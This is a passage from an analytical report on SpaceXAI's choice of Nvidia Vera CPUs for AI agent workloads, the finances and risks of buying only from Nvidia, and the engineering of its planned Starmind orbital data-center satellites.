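If a core 1.8 times as fast sped up only those same parts, the CPU's share of the work would finish 1.12 to 1.26 times as fast. Vera could do better because it gains speed by completing more instructions per cycle and hiding memory delays, which a higher clock does not do, but no core can speed up a download.

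Slow tasks benefited most. With one agent, the 95th-percentile task time fell from 109 to 82 seconds, a factor of 1.33, and the number of tasks longer than 100 seconds fell from four to one. This supports Nvidia's argument about reinforcement learning.

The same data offer some support for AMD and Intel's case for more cores. Going from one agent on one core to eight agents on eight cores raised the mean time per task from about 25 to 29 seconds, so eight cores did about seven times the work of one. Raising the clock of all eight from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz cut the mean from 33.6 to 28.3 seconds, so they did only 1.19 times as much work. (The 1.34 in the table is for the median task, but throughput depends on the mean.) A higher clock also generally requires a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. An operator with thousands of waiting tasks and a fixed power supply would do better to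 add cores.

The memory result is weak evidence about whether agents need Vera's bandwidth. Even at the slower setting, the desktop could move about 38 GB/s, and one agent had all of it. On a busy Vera chip, each core's share is about 14 GB/s. The test shows that one coding agent doesn't need 77 GB/s, but it doesn't show whether 88 agents can manage without fast memory. The researchers did not repeat the memory test with eight agents.

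Results from a desktop chip are an imperfect guide in other ways. Eight agents compete for cache and memory far less than hundreds do, and a small model may attempt lighter work than Grok would. Server cores also run more slowly, and a 64-core model from the comparable Intel server generation reaches at most 3.9 GHz. The slower clocks matter less than they seem to, because the eight agents got nearly all their median speed-up between 2.5 and 4.5 GHz, a range that largely overlaps with server clocks.

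### When extra cores help

Some commands can use many cores. A build tool can compile dozens of the shop's files at once, but a test that depends on the previous test's result has to wait. Chang and colleagues chose ten Terminal-Bench tasks with heavy code execution and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. In the three examples they show, more cores shortened the sandbox's work and moved the bottleneck towards the model. The Brown study found almost no benefit from extra cores on the same benchmark, but it included lighter tasks and used commands from a different model.

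Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, tested agents on a server that received a new request every two seconds on average. They increased the number of cores shared by all the tools from two to eight. They also replayed the model's responses at the recorded speed, half that speed and a third of it.

| Speed-up from two cores to eight | Model at recorded speed | Half speed | One third |
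|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 13.0× | 10.3× | 8.9× |
| Coding | 1.88× | 1.25× | 1.09× |
| Web search | 1.04× | 1.03× | 1.02× |

Retrieval was 13 times as fast with eight cores as with two because the extra cores mostly cleared a backlog. With two cores, requests arrived faster than the server could finish them, so waits kept growing. Faster cores would also have shortened the queue, so the 13-fold gain is evidence for having enough capacity, not specifically for AMD's approach of adding cores.

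For coding, extra cores helped more when the model was fast. Tool calls seldom overlap with a slow model, but a fast one sends them close enough together that they compete for the CPU. SpaceXAI's planned Vera Rubin systems should increase this competition.

Web search gained almost nothing because the agent was waiting for other companies' servers. One set of coding tasks was limited by the disk instead. Even at the lowest load, it wrote about 200 MB/s, close to the disk's maximum of 207 MB/s, so a faster disk would have helped more than any CPU.

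Choi and colleagues also tried allowing only one running tool per core, which sped up retrieval by a factor of 3.2 on average but slowed coding by a factor of 2.8. A coding tool often holds its slot while using little CPU time, and across whole requests the coding agents used only about a fifth of a core on average. Counting one sandbox per core, as Nvidia does for its rack, therefore probably understates how many coding agents a server can hold. Intel's figure of about four per core looks more plausible, at least until several agents start compiling at once.

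This study is also limited because the researchers used a rented virtual machine on an older AMD server chip and because, as Adiletta and colleagues point out, the results don't separate physical cores from threads.

Agents on the same chip can also slow each other down. Chang and colleagues ran one software installation task in eight sandboxes at once. The mean time was 54 seconds when each sandbox had 16 CPUs to itself, and 66 seconds, or 22% longer, when all eight shared the same 128 CPUs. The researchers could not say whether the cache, the memory or the scheduling of tasks was responsible.

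The operator got this improvement just by assigning CPUs, though Nvidia could cite it as evidence for predictable hardware. Adiletta and colleagues also found shorter delays when each agent had its own core, which SpaceXAI could arrange on an x86 server.

### Which agents suit which chip

Faster cores suit an agent whose user is waiting and whose commands have to run in order. The shop's programmer is an example, provided the tests spend their time computing. Faster cores also suit reinforcement learning with long sequential tests and a deadline. Nvidia gives an example, with illustrative rather than measured figures, in which an ordinary CPU finishes 45 per cent of its evaluations in time and Vera finishes up to 85 per cent. The real gain depends on how many evaluations would otherwise narrowly miss the deadline.

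More cores suit agents that work in the background, such as one that checks thousands of the shop's old orders overnight. Each order can take three seconds instead of two, as long as the job finishes by morning. Dense chips also suit the databases and web services in AMD's model, and large fleets of coding agents that spend most of their time waiting. Nvidia allows for this division in its post, writing that "more cores increase parallelism across workflows" while faster cores determine how quickly each workflow advances.

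Large parallel builds could gain more from either faster cores or more cores. They can use many cores, but the final steps often have to run in order, and Vera's result on the Linux kernel shows that 88 fast cores can compile very quickly. Agents that mostly search the web should run on whatever is cheapest.

SpaceXAI probably runs agents of every kind, so a mixture of chips might suit it best. Public evidence doesn't show what the proportion should be, because no test has compared full Vera servers with full servers using dense x86 chips on the same agent tasks while measuring their power use.

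### A test that would decide

Such a test would start with recordings of SpaceXAI's agents doing coding, retrieval, training and any other work the company runs in large volume. Testers would replay the model's responses with their original delays so that every chip receives the same tool calls. They should actually run the commands, in the sandboxes SpaceXAI uses for customers, and check that the results are correct on both Arm and x86.

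The candidates should include Vera, AMD's 96-core and 256-core Venice chips and Intel's Xeon 6+. If Vera were compared with only one x86 chip, the choice of that chip would determine the result, as it did in July. Each maker should be free to tune its compiler, scheduling and power settings.

Each system would then get the same electrical power, measured at the rack's supply to include memory, networking and cooling fans. A second comparison would give each system the same budget, including electricity over the life of the servers. The testers would add agents gradually and record how many tasks each system finishes per hour and how long the slowest 1 per cent of tasks take.

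Which rack does better would depend largely on the limit set for that delay. If the shop's tests take two seconds on a fast core and three on a slow one, a limit of two and a half seconds rules out the slow cores, however many there are. With a limit of ten seconds, the dense rack may well finish more work. The testers should therefore publish results for several limits, and SpaceXAI should choose the limit that suits its users and training runs.

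Part of this method already exists. According to Nvidia, the AA-AgentPerf benchmark for AI systems measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting speed targets. But it simulates tool calls with typical CPU times, as Nvidia explains in another post, so it can't measure differences in CPU speed. A version that ran the tool calls would come close to the test described here.

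## What SpaceXAI gains and risks by buying only from Nvidia

On 4 August, twenty days before the Vera announcement, Musk told investors that SpaceX had "decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA". Having made that decision, the company had no use for a test of rival chips. According to the earnings call transcript (SpaceX, 2026), Musk considers Vera Rubin the best AI computer and values the "close cooperation" between the two companies. Later in the call he mentioned a benefit that may matter more, an "understanding" with Nvidia that SpaceX will receive "a very significant percent of their GPUs next year".

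Musk described a decision and an understanding, but he did not mention a contract, a guaranteed number of chips or a penalty for buying elsewhere, so either company may be free to change its plans. He was also talking about AI computers, not servers for agents' tools. His remarks therefore don't rule out AMD or Intel processors for ordinary programs, although the Vera announcement fits a policy of buying everything from Nvidia.

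### SpaceX's computing capacity

SpaceX reports its capacity as "nameplate compute", which its quarterly filing defines as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their "all-in" power draw, excluding cooling and other building loads (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). Racks of standalone Vera CPUs have no GPUs, so SpaceXAI could apparently install thousands of them without changing the capacity reported to investors.

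| Date | Nameplate compute |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 0.4 GW |
| End of March 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| End of September 2026 | 1.7 GW |
| End of 2026 (target) | over 2 GW in the August call, 2.5–3 GW in the October call |
| End of 2027 (target) | "closer to 10" GW than 5 in August, at least 13 GW in October |

Some reports gave the August target for 2027 as 10 megawatts, which is less than 1 per cent of what SpaceX already had.

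The target for this year looks attainable. In October, Musk expected to install about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors a month, according to a Chinese account of the call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors estimates that each processor accounts for 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts. Three months at that rate would add 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts, bringing the total to 2.5 to 2.9 gigawatts.

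The 2027 target is much harder. SpaceX would have to add 2.5 gigawatts a quarter, about eight times what it added in the third quarter of 2026. Musk planned to keep adding 200,000 chips a month while moving mainly to Vera Rubin. Even if each new chip accounted for 4 kilowatts, a year at that pace would add 9.6 gigawatts, slightly less than the 10 he wants. Knuhtsen and colleagues still think 13 gigawatts is possible. By early November they had found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity in all.

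### Whose work the machines do

According to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), revenue at SpaceX's AI segment, now called Super Intelligence, rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. Capital spending across the whole company was $19.6 billion in the third quarter. Not all of that went to AI, but AI accounted for $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion spent in the second quarter. SpaceX expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter.

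SpaceX's shares fell 14 per cent after the August results. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) attributes the fall to heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Second-quarter spending was 47.5 per cent higher than analysts had expected.

Some of the machines run SpaceX's own products. Musk said in October that Grok Bot, which companies can use like a virtual employee, might eventually take up most of the computing capacity. SpaceX also owns the programming tool Cursor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Cursor had adopted Vera for its coding agents in March, before SpaceX bought it. Those agents do the same kind of work as the agent fixing the online shop.

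Other AI companies rent much of the rest. Bavto (2026) gives the terms of the Anthropic and Google contracts. Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* gives the terms for Reflection, another AI developer, and The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) gives those for an unnamed fourth customer.

| Customer | Payment per month | Period | Capacity |
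|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | to May 2029 | all of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | about 110,000 GPUs, mainly in Colossus 2 |
| Reflection | $150 million | July 2026 to June 2029 | GB300 GPUs in Colossus 2 |
| Not named | $1.11 billion | from December 2026 | not disclosed |

Together these come to $3.43 billion a month, or about $41 billion a year. But SpaceX may not receive this income for the contracts' full terms. It signed the Anthropic and Google contracts in the second quarter, and they are worth about $75 billion if they run to the end, but SiliconANGLE reports only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all of that quarter's cloud agreements. The most likely explanation is that the customers can leave early. If they did, SpaceX would still own the hardware.

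### Whether tenants would use Vera too

Nvidia's August release links the standalone CPUs to SpaceXAI's own agents and doesn't mention tenants. The only hint that tenants might use them too is in Google's contract, which, according to Saleem, covers "CPUs, memory, and other related components" as well as GPUs. The hint is weak because every GPU server needs host CPUs and Google signed more than two months before the Vera announcement.

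Tenants can also run their agents' tools elsewhere. Sending the shop's short test results from another data center would add only a small fraction of a second. Google has plenty of its own CPUs. Anthropic received a Vera server directly from Nvidia in May and could buy more without going through SpaceX. A smaller company such as Reflection would have more reason to rent CPUs beside its GPUs.

Vera will therefore probably serve Grok and Cursor first, which could still be a lot of work. Musk expects to use only about 10 per cent of SpaceX's capacity to train Grok, but he did not say how much of the rest SpaceX would use to run its own products and how much it would rent to others.

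### Why early delivery can be worth more than a discount

Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said in August that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. Bavto objected that the company never said which costs it was counting. We can roughly check Johnsen's claim using the Google contract.

Google's 110,000 GPUs amount to 0.15 to 0.22 gigawatts of capacity, at 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts each. Cape Fear Advisors puts SpaceX's cost at $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $3.5 billion to $7.6 billion for this capacity. SpaceX would recover that in roughly four to eight months at $920 million a month, before paying for electricity, staff and interest. Johnsen's claim is therefore plausible, at least for this contract.

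If a rival supplier cut the cost of the whole installation by 10 per cent but delivered a month later, SpaceX would save $350 million to $760 million and lose $920 million in rent. While customers pay this much, a buyer should care more about early delivery than a low price. A large share of Nvidia's output could easily be worth more to SpaceX than the discount it might get by making suppliers compete.

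Customers also want Nvidia's chips specifically. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google could end its contract if SpaceX failed to provide access to them by 30 September, with a one-month grace period. SpaceX could not have met that deadline with AMD's GPUs. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) describes SpaceX's stockpile of Nvidia GPUs as one of the big draws of its data center business.

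The value of a guaranteed share depends on whether chips are the bottleneck. In October, Musk said that power, cooling and other infrastructure held back AI companies more than chips did. If so, SpaceX could receive GPUs faster than it can switch them on, and priority at Nvidia would be worth little. To avoid this, SpaceX plans to overbuild infrastructure, adding 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027 for about 10 gigawatts of new computing. If that works, the supply of GPUs will again limit how fast SpaceX grows.

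### One supplier and one kind of machine

SpaceXAI already has a lot of experience with Nvidia's Arm processors. According to Saleem, Colossus 2 contains over 550,000 GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems. These systems have one Grace CPU, Vera's predecessor, for every two GPUs, so Colossus 2 has about 275,000 Grace CPUs. The engineers who run them already need Arm versions of much of their software, so they have less to convert for Vera.

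Colossus 1 is often cited as an example of what happens without such uniformity. It combines H100 and H200 GPUs with about 30,000 newer GB200s. In large training runs, GPUs split each step and then exchange results, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Saleem writes that the mixture makes the site less attractive for training Grok and that xAI used 11 per cent of its available computing power. SpaceX has since rented the whole site to Anthropic.

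Colossus 1 contains a mix of GPU generations even though all of its GPUs came from Nvidia, because Nvidia releases new generations faster than SpaceX retires old ones. With Vera Rubin, SpaceX will have three generations running at once. A uniform cluster requires a single large purchase, such as the 440,000 Vera Rubin processors for the training cluster that Musk wants to finish by the end of June 2027. Buying only from Nvidia may help SpaceX get that many at once.

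### What SpaceX gives up

Bavto's main concern is that exclusivity "concentrates the schedule risk of the buildout in a single supply chain". At Google's rental price per GPU, 200,000 GPUs earn about $1.7 billion a month. If Nvidia delivered one month's batch a month late, SpaceX would lose that much revenue and have no second supplier. In the August release, Nvidia reserved sole discretion over the timing of its products.

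If another problem like the Linux scheduling one came to light after installation, it would slow all of SpaceXAI's agent servers at once because they share a design. A company with some x86 servers could move its most urgent work to those.

SpaceX has probably weakened its position on price too. A buyer can get a better offer from Nvidia by credibly threatening to buy from AMD, and Musk has publicly said he won't. But SpaceX is a very large customer. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that its chip purchases in 2027 would equal 29 to 58 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its recent rate, compared with 16 per cent for Nvidia's largest direct customer. The real share may well be lower, because the estimate predates Nvidia's latest results and assumes that SpaceX hits its targets.

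SpaceX's size as a buyer gives it the least bargaining power now, when it is buying the most, because GPUs are scarce and Nvidia can sell any that SpaceX refuses to someone else. If demand fell, Nvidia would badly need SpaceX's orders, and SpaceX could ask for a lower price.

SpaceX may later have another source of bargaining power. It plans to make its own chips at Terafab, a huge factory project in Texas, and expects volume production in 2028. New chip factories can easily run late, but Nvidia has to consider when it sets prices that SpaceX might make its own chips. The plan also suggests that SpaceX may buy exclusively from Nvidia for only the next two years or so.

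SpaceX is making it harder for itself to leave Nvidia. It is simplifying the NVL72 rack for its satellite and also intends to use the new design on the ground. Musk expects it to cost less and work better than the normal rack. If he is right, SpaceX will save money on every Nvidia system it installs, but it will have built its racks and cooling around Nvidia's hardware.

### Exclusivity makes less sense for CPUs

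Most of these advantages concern GPUs. Tenants ask for them by name, SpaceX needs them in enormous numbers, and they are hard to replace without rewriting a lot of software. The shop's Python tests, by contrast, can run on an Arm or an x86 CPU.

SpaceXAI could keep buying GPUs only from Nvidia while running, say, a tenth of its agents on AMD or Intel servers. It would have to maintain two versions of its sandbox software, but it could keep comparing prices and speeds and would have a fallback if Vera were late. AMD's best chips are also in short supply, so this would not guarantee lower prices or faster delivery.

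SpaceXAI's decision to buy Vera is weaker evidence of the CPU's quality than the same decision by a company that didn't need Nvidia's GPUs. A company that depends on Nvidia for scarce GPUs has a reason to buy its CPUs too, even if they are only about as good as AMD's. Nobody has reported, however, that Nvidia made buying CPUs a condition of supplying GPUs.

### Nvidia's money in its customer

Nvidia has also invested in xAI. xAI named Nvidia and AMD as strategic investors in a December 2024 funding round, and Nvidia again in a $20 billion round in January 2026. SpaceX bought xAI with SpaceX shares a month later, so any xAI shares that Nvidia still held would have become SpaceX shares. Press reports in October 2025 also said that a separate company, set up with the investment firm Valor, would buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to xAI, and that Nvidia would put up to $2 billion into it.

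Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Nvidia gives money to a customer, the customer spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports a sale that it partly funded. The lease company closely fits this description. Some of the equipment is also left out of SpaceX's reported capital spending. Cape Fear Advisors found $3.9 billion of it in the first half of 2026 under other financing, the category that includes the Valor leases.

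The sums are too small to explain SpaceX's orders, though. At its second-quarter rate, the company spends $2 billion on AI infrastructure in about 12 days. It raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June and another $25 billion from bonds, and it ended that month with $100 billion in cash and securities. Nearly all the money it spends on chips must come from other investors, lenders and customers. AMD also invested in xAI, and Musk still ruled out AMD's systems.

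A longer loop deserves more concern. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which now pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing, and SpaceX buys its hardware from Nvidia. The full $10 billion would cover eight months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. The sales are real, since people use the GPUs, but the same shock could hit all three companies. If investors lost confidence in AI, Anthropic might rent less computing and SpaceX might order less hardware while Nvidia's shares in its customers lost value.

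### How many Vera CPUs come with a gigawatt

With 36 Vera CPUs in every NVL72 rack, the number per gigawatt depends on how much power a rack draws.

Cape Fear Advisors puts the GB300's power draw at up to 2.0 kilowatts per GPU, or 144 kilowatts for a rack of 72. A rack of the more powerful Rubin GPUs should draw at least that much. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gives an upper limit. If those GPUs account for the growth from 2 to 10 gigawatts that SpaceX planned in August, each uses at most 4 kilowatts, or 288 kilowatts per rack. The middle row of the table uses a round number between 144 and 288 kilowatts.

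| Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | Rubin GPUs | Vera CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 kW | about 6,900 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 200 kW | 5,000 | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| 288 kW | about 3,500 | 250,000 | 125,000 |

If Musk's figure of 440,000 for the planned training cluster refers to GPUs, the cluster will contain 220,000 Vera CPUs.

SpaceXAI has not disclosed the size of its standalone orders, and it can't be inferred from these figures. The CPUs in the table come with the GPUs SpaceX is buying, and it would get the same number if it cancelled its plan for separate agent servers. More host CPUs don't clearly mean a bigger or smaller standalone order, either. Any spare cores in the racks could run some of the agents' tools, but more GPUs can also support more agents, which need more sandboxes.

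A standalone CPU order has its own power budget. AMD estimates that a rack of 256 Vera CPUs draws 185 kilowatts. At that rate, 10 megawatts would supply 54 racks, with about 13,800 CPUs and 1.2 million cores. If each sandbox used one core, SpaceXAI could run more than a million sandboxes with less than a thousandth of the power it plans to have for computing at the end of 2027.

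## Whether the same hardware can work in orbit

Starmind is SpaceX's plan for a fleet of solar-powered computing satellites. The first model, AI1, would carry roughly one rack of AI hardware. SpaceX's *Starmind* lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150, on a satellite 70 meters wide and 20 meters high. According to Quartz (2026), the solar panels supply 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, so they must cover about 600 square meters. At peak load, the computing hardware would use all the panels' output, so the pumps and lasers would presumably run on batteries.

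Musk hasn't changed his date for the first launch, the fourth quarter of 2027, since August. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reported that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, also spoke of 2027 at a conference on 10 September. The schedule has little slack, because SpaceX expects its satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas, to start mass production in "late 2027" at the earliest.

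The design has since changed. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. It will go into Starmind satellites and potentially other AI spacecraft, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). SpaceX describes AI1 as "AI chip vendor agnostic", so at least on paper it could use another company's chips.

### How much of a rack fits in the satellite

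In June Musk compared the payload to a rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which draws around 140 kilowatts on the ground, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. Two months later the plan was for Vera Rubin, which needs more power. SpaceX's targets for its ground data centers imply between 144 and 288 kilowatts per NVL72 rack. If a rack draws 200 kilowatts, the satellite's average supply would cover 60 per cent of that.

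With all 72 GPUs, 120 kilowatts comes to 1.67 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, memory and networking. The "optimized" NVL72 will therefore probably have fewer GPUs or run them more slowly. Running them more slowly would sacrifice less performance, because chips use disproportionately more power near their top speeds. The 36 Vera CPUs would use 9 to 16 kilowatts at their rated power, or about a tenth of the average supply.

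Weight is an even tighter limit. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton for the vehicle, so a 150-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons. A ground rack of the previous generation weighs about 1.4 tons. That would leave 700 kilograms for the solar panels, radiators, pumps and everything else, so SpaceX has to take a lot of metal out of the rack.

### The license

On 30 January, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites. It asked for up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers and for exemptions from the usual deployment deadlines and surety bond, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November, over the objections of Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical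 Society.

SpaceX did not get everything it asked for. The license covers altitudes up to 1,002 kilometers (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). It requires no bond but sets deadlines. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the million approved satellites by 2035, and half by November 2038. SpaceX could delay the first launch by several years without putting the license at risk.

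The altitude condition is stricter. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan only for orbits below 600 kilometers, where thin air still pulls dead satellites down fairly quickly. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a sample layout in which all 998,240 satellites fly above 680 kilometers. AI1 would fly at roughly 600 kilometers, so the first satellites might need only a slightly lower orbit. SpaceX needs further approval for the fleet it described.

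SpaceX told critics worried about debris that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit and that the new fleet would occupy 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers in altitude. Having only one inactive satellite is a good record, but the small share of space is less reassuring because the satellites would cross each other's paths at several kilometers a second. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead objects in orbit. A 1 per cent failure rate among a million satellites would mean 10,000 failures.

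The FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense, so its approval is no evidence that they do.

### SpaceX's case for sunlight

New data centers on the ground struggle to get enough electricity, which is the starting point of SpaceX's argument for putting them in orbit. A satellite needs no grid connection, land or local permit. In a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, it is in sunlight almost all the time, so it doesn't need a large battery. A square meter there receives about 33 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day, roughly five times as much as in a sunny desert.

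SpaceX also owns most of what such a project requires. It builds its own rockets and has made more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites, which already pass data to each other by laser. A rival would have to buy launches, possibly from SpaceX. Once SpaceX has a working design, it can build thousands of copies without negotiating with a new utility each time.

Not all the satellites would be in constant sunlight, though. In the sample layout, half of them orbit at a tilt of about 30 degrees to the equator. These would pass through the Earth's shadow on most orbits and spend up to about a third of their time there, so they would need big batteries or have to stop working while in shadow.

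Launching enough hardware is the harder problem. SpaceX says it wants to launch 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year. At 70 kilowatts per ton, that is about 1.4 million tons, or 14,000 launches if its new rocket, Starship, carries 100 tons each time. Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, by Canales's count, and Starship has reached orbit twice. Those 145 launches could carry about one gigawatt of computing, compared with the 13 gigawatts SpaceX wants on the ground by the end of 2027. SpaceX can apply for more launches, but in 2028 even a very successful Starmind would be a small addition to Colossus.

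### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On the ground, water carries the heat out of the rack. In orbit there is no outside air or water to take it, so the satellite pumps liquid from the chips through large panels, which give off the heat as infrared light.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law determines how large the panels must be. A surface emits *εσT*⁴ watts per square meter, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and *ε* is the emissivity, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the surface radiates. A panel at 330 K (57 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 605 watts per square meter from each face, or about 1.2 kilowatts from both. Radiating 120 kilowatts therefore takes 99 square meters of panel.

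The panel also absorbs heat. Infrared light from the Earth adds roughly 0.1 kilowatts per square meter of panel, even when the panel is edge-on to the ground. If one face points at the Sun and its coating absorbs a fifth of the sunlight, that adds nearly 0.3 kilowatts more per square meter.

| Radiator at 330 K | Net heat shed per m² | Area for 120 kW | Area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing absorbed | 1.21 kW | 99 m² | 124 m² |
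| Earth's infrared absorbed | 1.10 kW | 109 m² | 136 m² |
| Earth's infrared and sunlight on one face | 0.83 kW | 145 m² | 181 m² |

SpaceX plans up to 110 square meters of radiators, according to Tom's Hardware. If that is the area of the panels and both faces radiate, it is just enough for the average load, as long as the satellite keeps the panels edge-on to the Sun. At the 150-kilowatt peak, the radiators would have to warm up to about 347 K, or 74 °C. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so hotter panels shed far more of it, but they also send hotter liquid back to the chips. The coolant could absorb the extra heat only during a short burst.

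Critics often compare this with the International Space Station, which needs 422 square meters to shed about 70 kilowatts. AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter. But the station's radiators run close to the freezing point of water, where the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives only about half as much heat per square meter. The rest of the difference probably comes from absorbed heat and the safety margins a crewed station needs.

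Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* argues that heat could be the real bottleneck, especially for installations of several megawatts. SpaceX avoids the largest radiators by putting only one rack in each satellite. In March, Musk pointed to the Starlink fleet and said, "It's safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space." That experience is relevant, but no Starlink satellite has to cool a 120-kilowatt computer.

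The design is therefore physically possible, but with very little margin. The remaining risk is in the engineering. The pumps, joints and folding panels have to work for years without a leak, so SpaceX has included redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids.

### Radiation, vibration and repairs

Fast charged particles hit electronics in orbit far more often than on the ground. One particle can flip a bit from 0 to 1, and years of exposure wear transistors out. A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection.

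A flipped bit matters more to some programs than to others. If it slightly changes one of a model's billions of parameters, the answer may well be the same. If it changes a price while the online shop's tests are running on a CPU, a correct program may fail or a faulty one may pass. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and an operator can run important jobs twice and compare the results, which takes twice the computing time.

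Tests of comparable chips are encouraging. In 2025 Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam. The chip's memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose Google expected a shielded chip to receive over five years in orbit, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures. Late that year the start-up Starcloud flew an Nvidia H100 GPU and ran small AI models on it. But these were tests of single chips, and a test of Google's chip is weak evidence about Vera. Leong calls Nvidia's Vera Rubin space modules "space-certified". There seem to be no published radiation results for a complete system with 36 CPUs and dozens of GPUs.

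The rack also has to survive the launch. An NVL72 is full of connectors, cold plates and hoses, and vibration testing on a shaker table can show which of them work loose. With no technician in orbit to push a connector back in, one loose connector might cut off a GPU for good, and a cracked hose might disable the whole satellite. Nvidia and SpaceX don't appear to have released results from such tests either.

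GPUs fail on the ground too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 6 per cent of the GPUs would have a fault each year. If each fault were permanent and nobody could replace the chip, a satellite that started with 72 GPUs would have about 53 after five years. The real loss could be smaller, since some faulty GPUs recover after a restart and SpaceX can run the hardware on the ground for a few weeks and replace any that fail early. It could also be larger, because radiation and repeated heating and cooling add to the wear.

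A satellite can keep working with fewer GPUs if its software routes around the failed ones. But its chips can't be upgraded, and five years is a long time for an AI chip. By then, a ground operator would have replaced the rack or moved it to lower-value work.

### Which agents could run there

AI1 would send its results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would pass them down to ground stations. Radio is only a backup. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that the FCC authorized it for emergency commands and to supplement the laser links.

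If an agent's model ran in orbit and its tools ran on the ground, signal delay would add little to its running time. Light covers 600 kilometers in two milliseconds, and a round trip through several satellites might take 50 milliseconds. An agent that makes 300 tool calls would spend 15 seconds on signal travel, compared with ten minutes waiting for the tools if each takes two seconds. This arrangement would suit many agents, because most tool calls and their results are short pieces of text. It would also leave the CPU work on the ground, possibly on the standalone Vera servers that SpaceXAI plans to install.

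The tools could instead run on the satellite's own Vera CPUs. A full set of 36 has 3,168 cores, enough for thousands of lightweight sandboxes. The shop's agent could upload the code once, then build and test it in orbit as often as needed. It would have trouble when a test needed the shop's live order database, a new software package or the supplier's x86 payment program. An operator could keep copies of popular packages on every satellite, but not copies of every customer's data.

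Large transfers take longer. At an illustrative speed of 10 gigabits a second, moving an 11-gigabyte KV cache would take about nine seconds, and moving the 115 gigabytes of text in the Georgia Tech and Intel retrieval test would take about a minute and a half. Thousands of satellites would also have to share Starlink's links to the ground with its internet customers.

Reinforcement learning on coding problems looks like a better fit. The problems, sandboxes and tests can all stay on board, and nobody is waiting for an answer. The satellite only has to send back the attempts and scores and occasionally receive the updated model. A one-terabyte model would take 13 minutes to arrive at the same 10 gigabits a second, so frequent updates would need a faster link. Training one model across many satellites would be much harder, because the GPUs exchange data at every step.

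Leong mentions another use, processing images and other data collected in space. A satellite that picks out the few useful images doesn't have to send all of them down. That is a sensible use for an orbital computer, but it seems unlikely to require thousands of racks.

### The launch price at which orbit competes

Musk has said that AI in space makes "extremely compelling sense" "as soon as the cost to orbit drops to a low number". Google estimated in 2025 that launching and running an orbital data center could cost about as much as the energy for one on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. Starcloud, which wants to build orbital data centers, has used prices from $30 per kilogram to the $500 that its chief executive cited in March, according to Canales. The price usually quoted for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy is around $1,500 per kilogram.

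The table applies these prices to a 2.1-ton satellite. It compares the launch cost with two costs on the ground: powering a 120-kilowatt load at four cents per kilowatt-hour, and renting 72 GPUs at the rate Google pays SpaceX.

| Launch price per kg | Cost of launching one AI1 | Same cost in electricity | Same cost in GPU rent |
|---|---|---|---|
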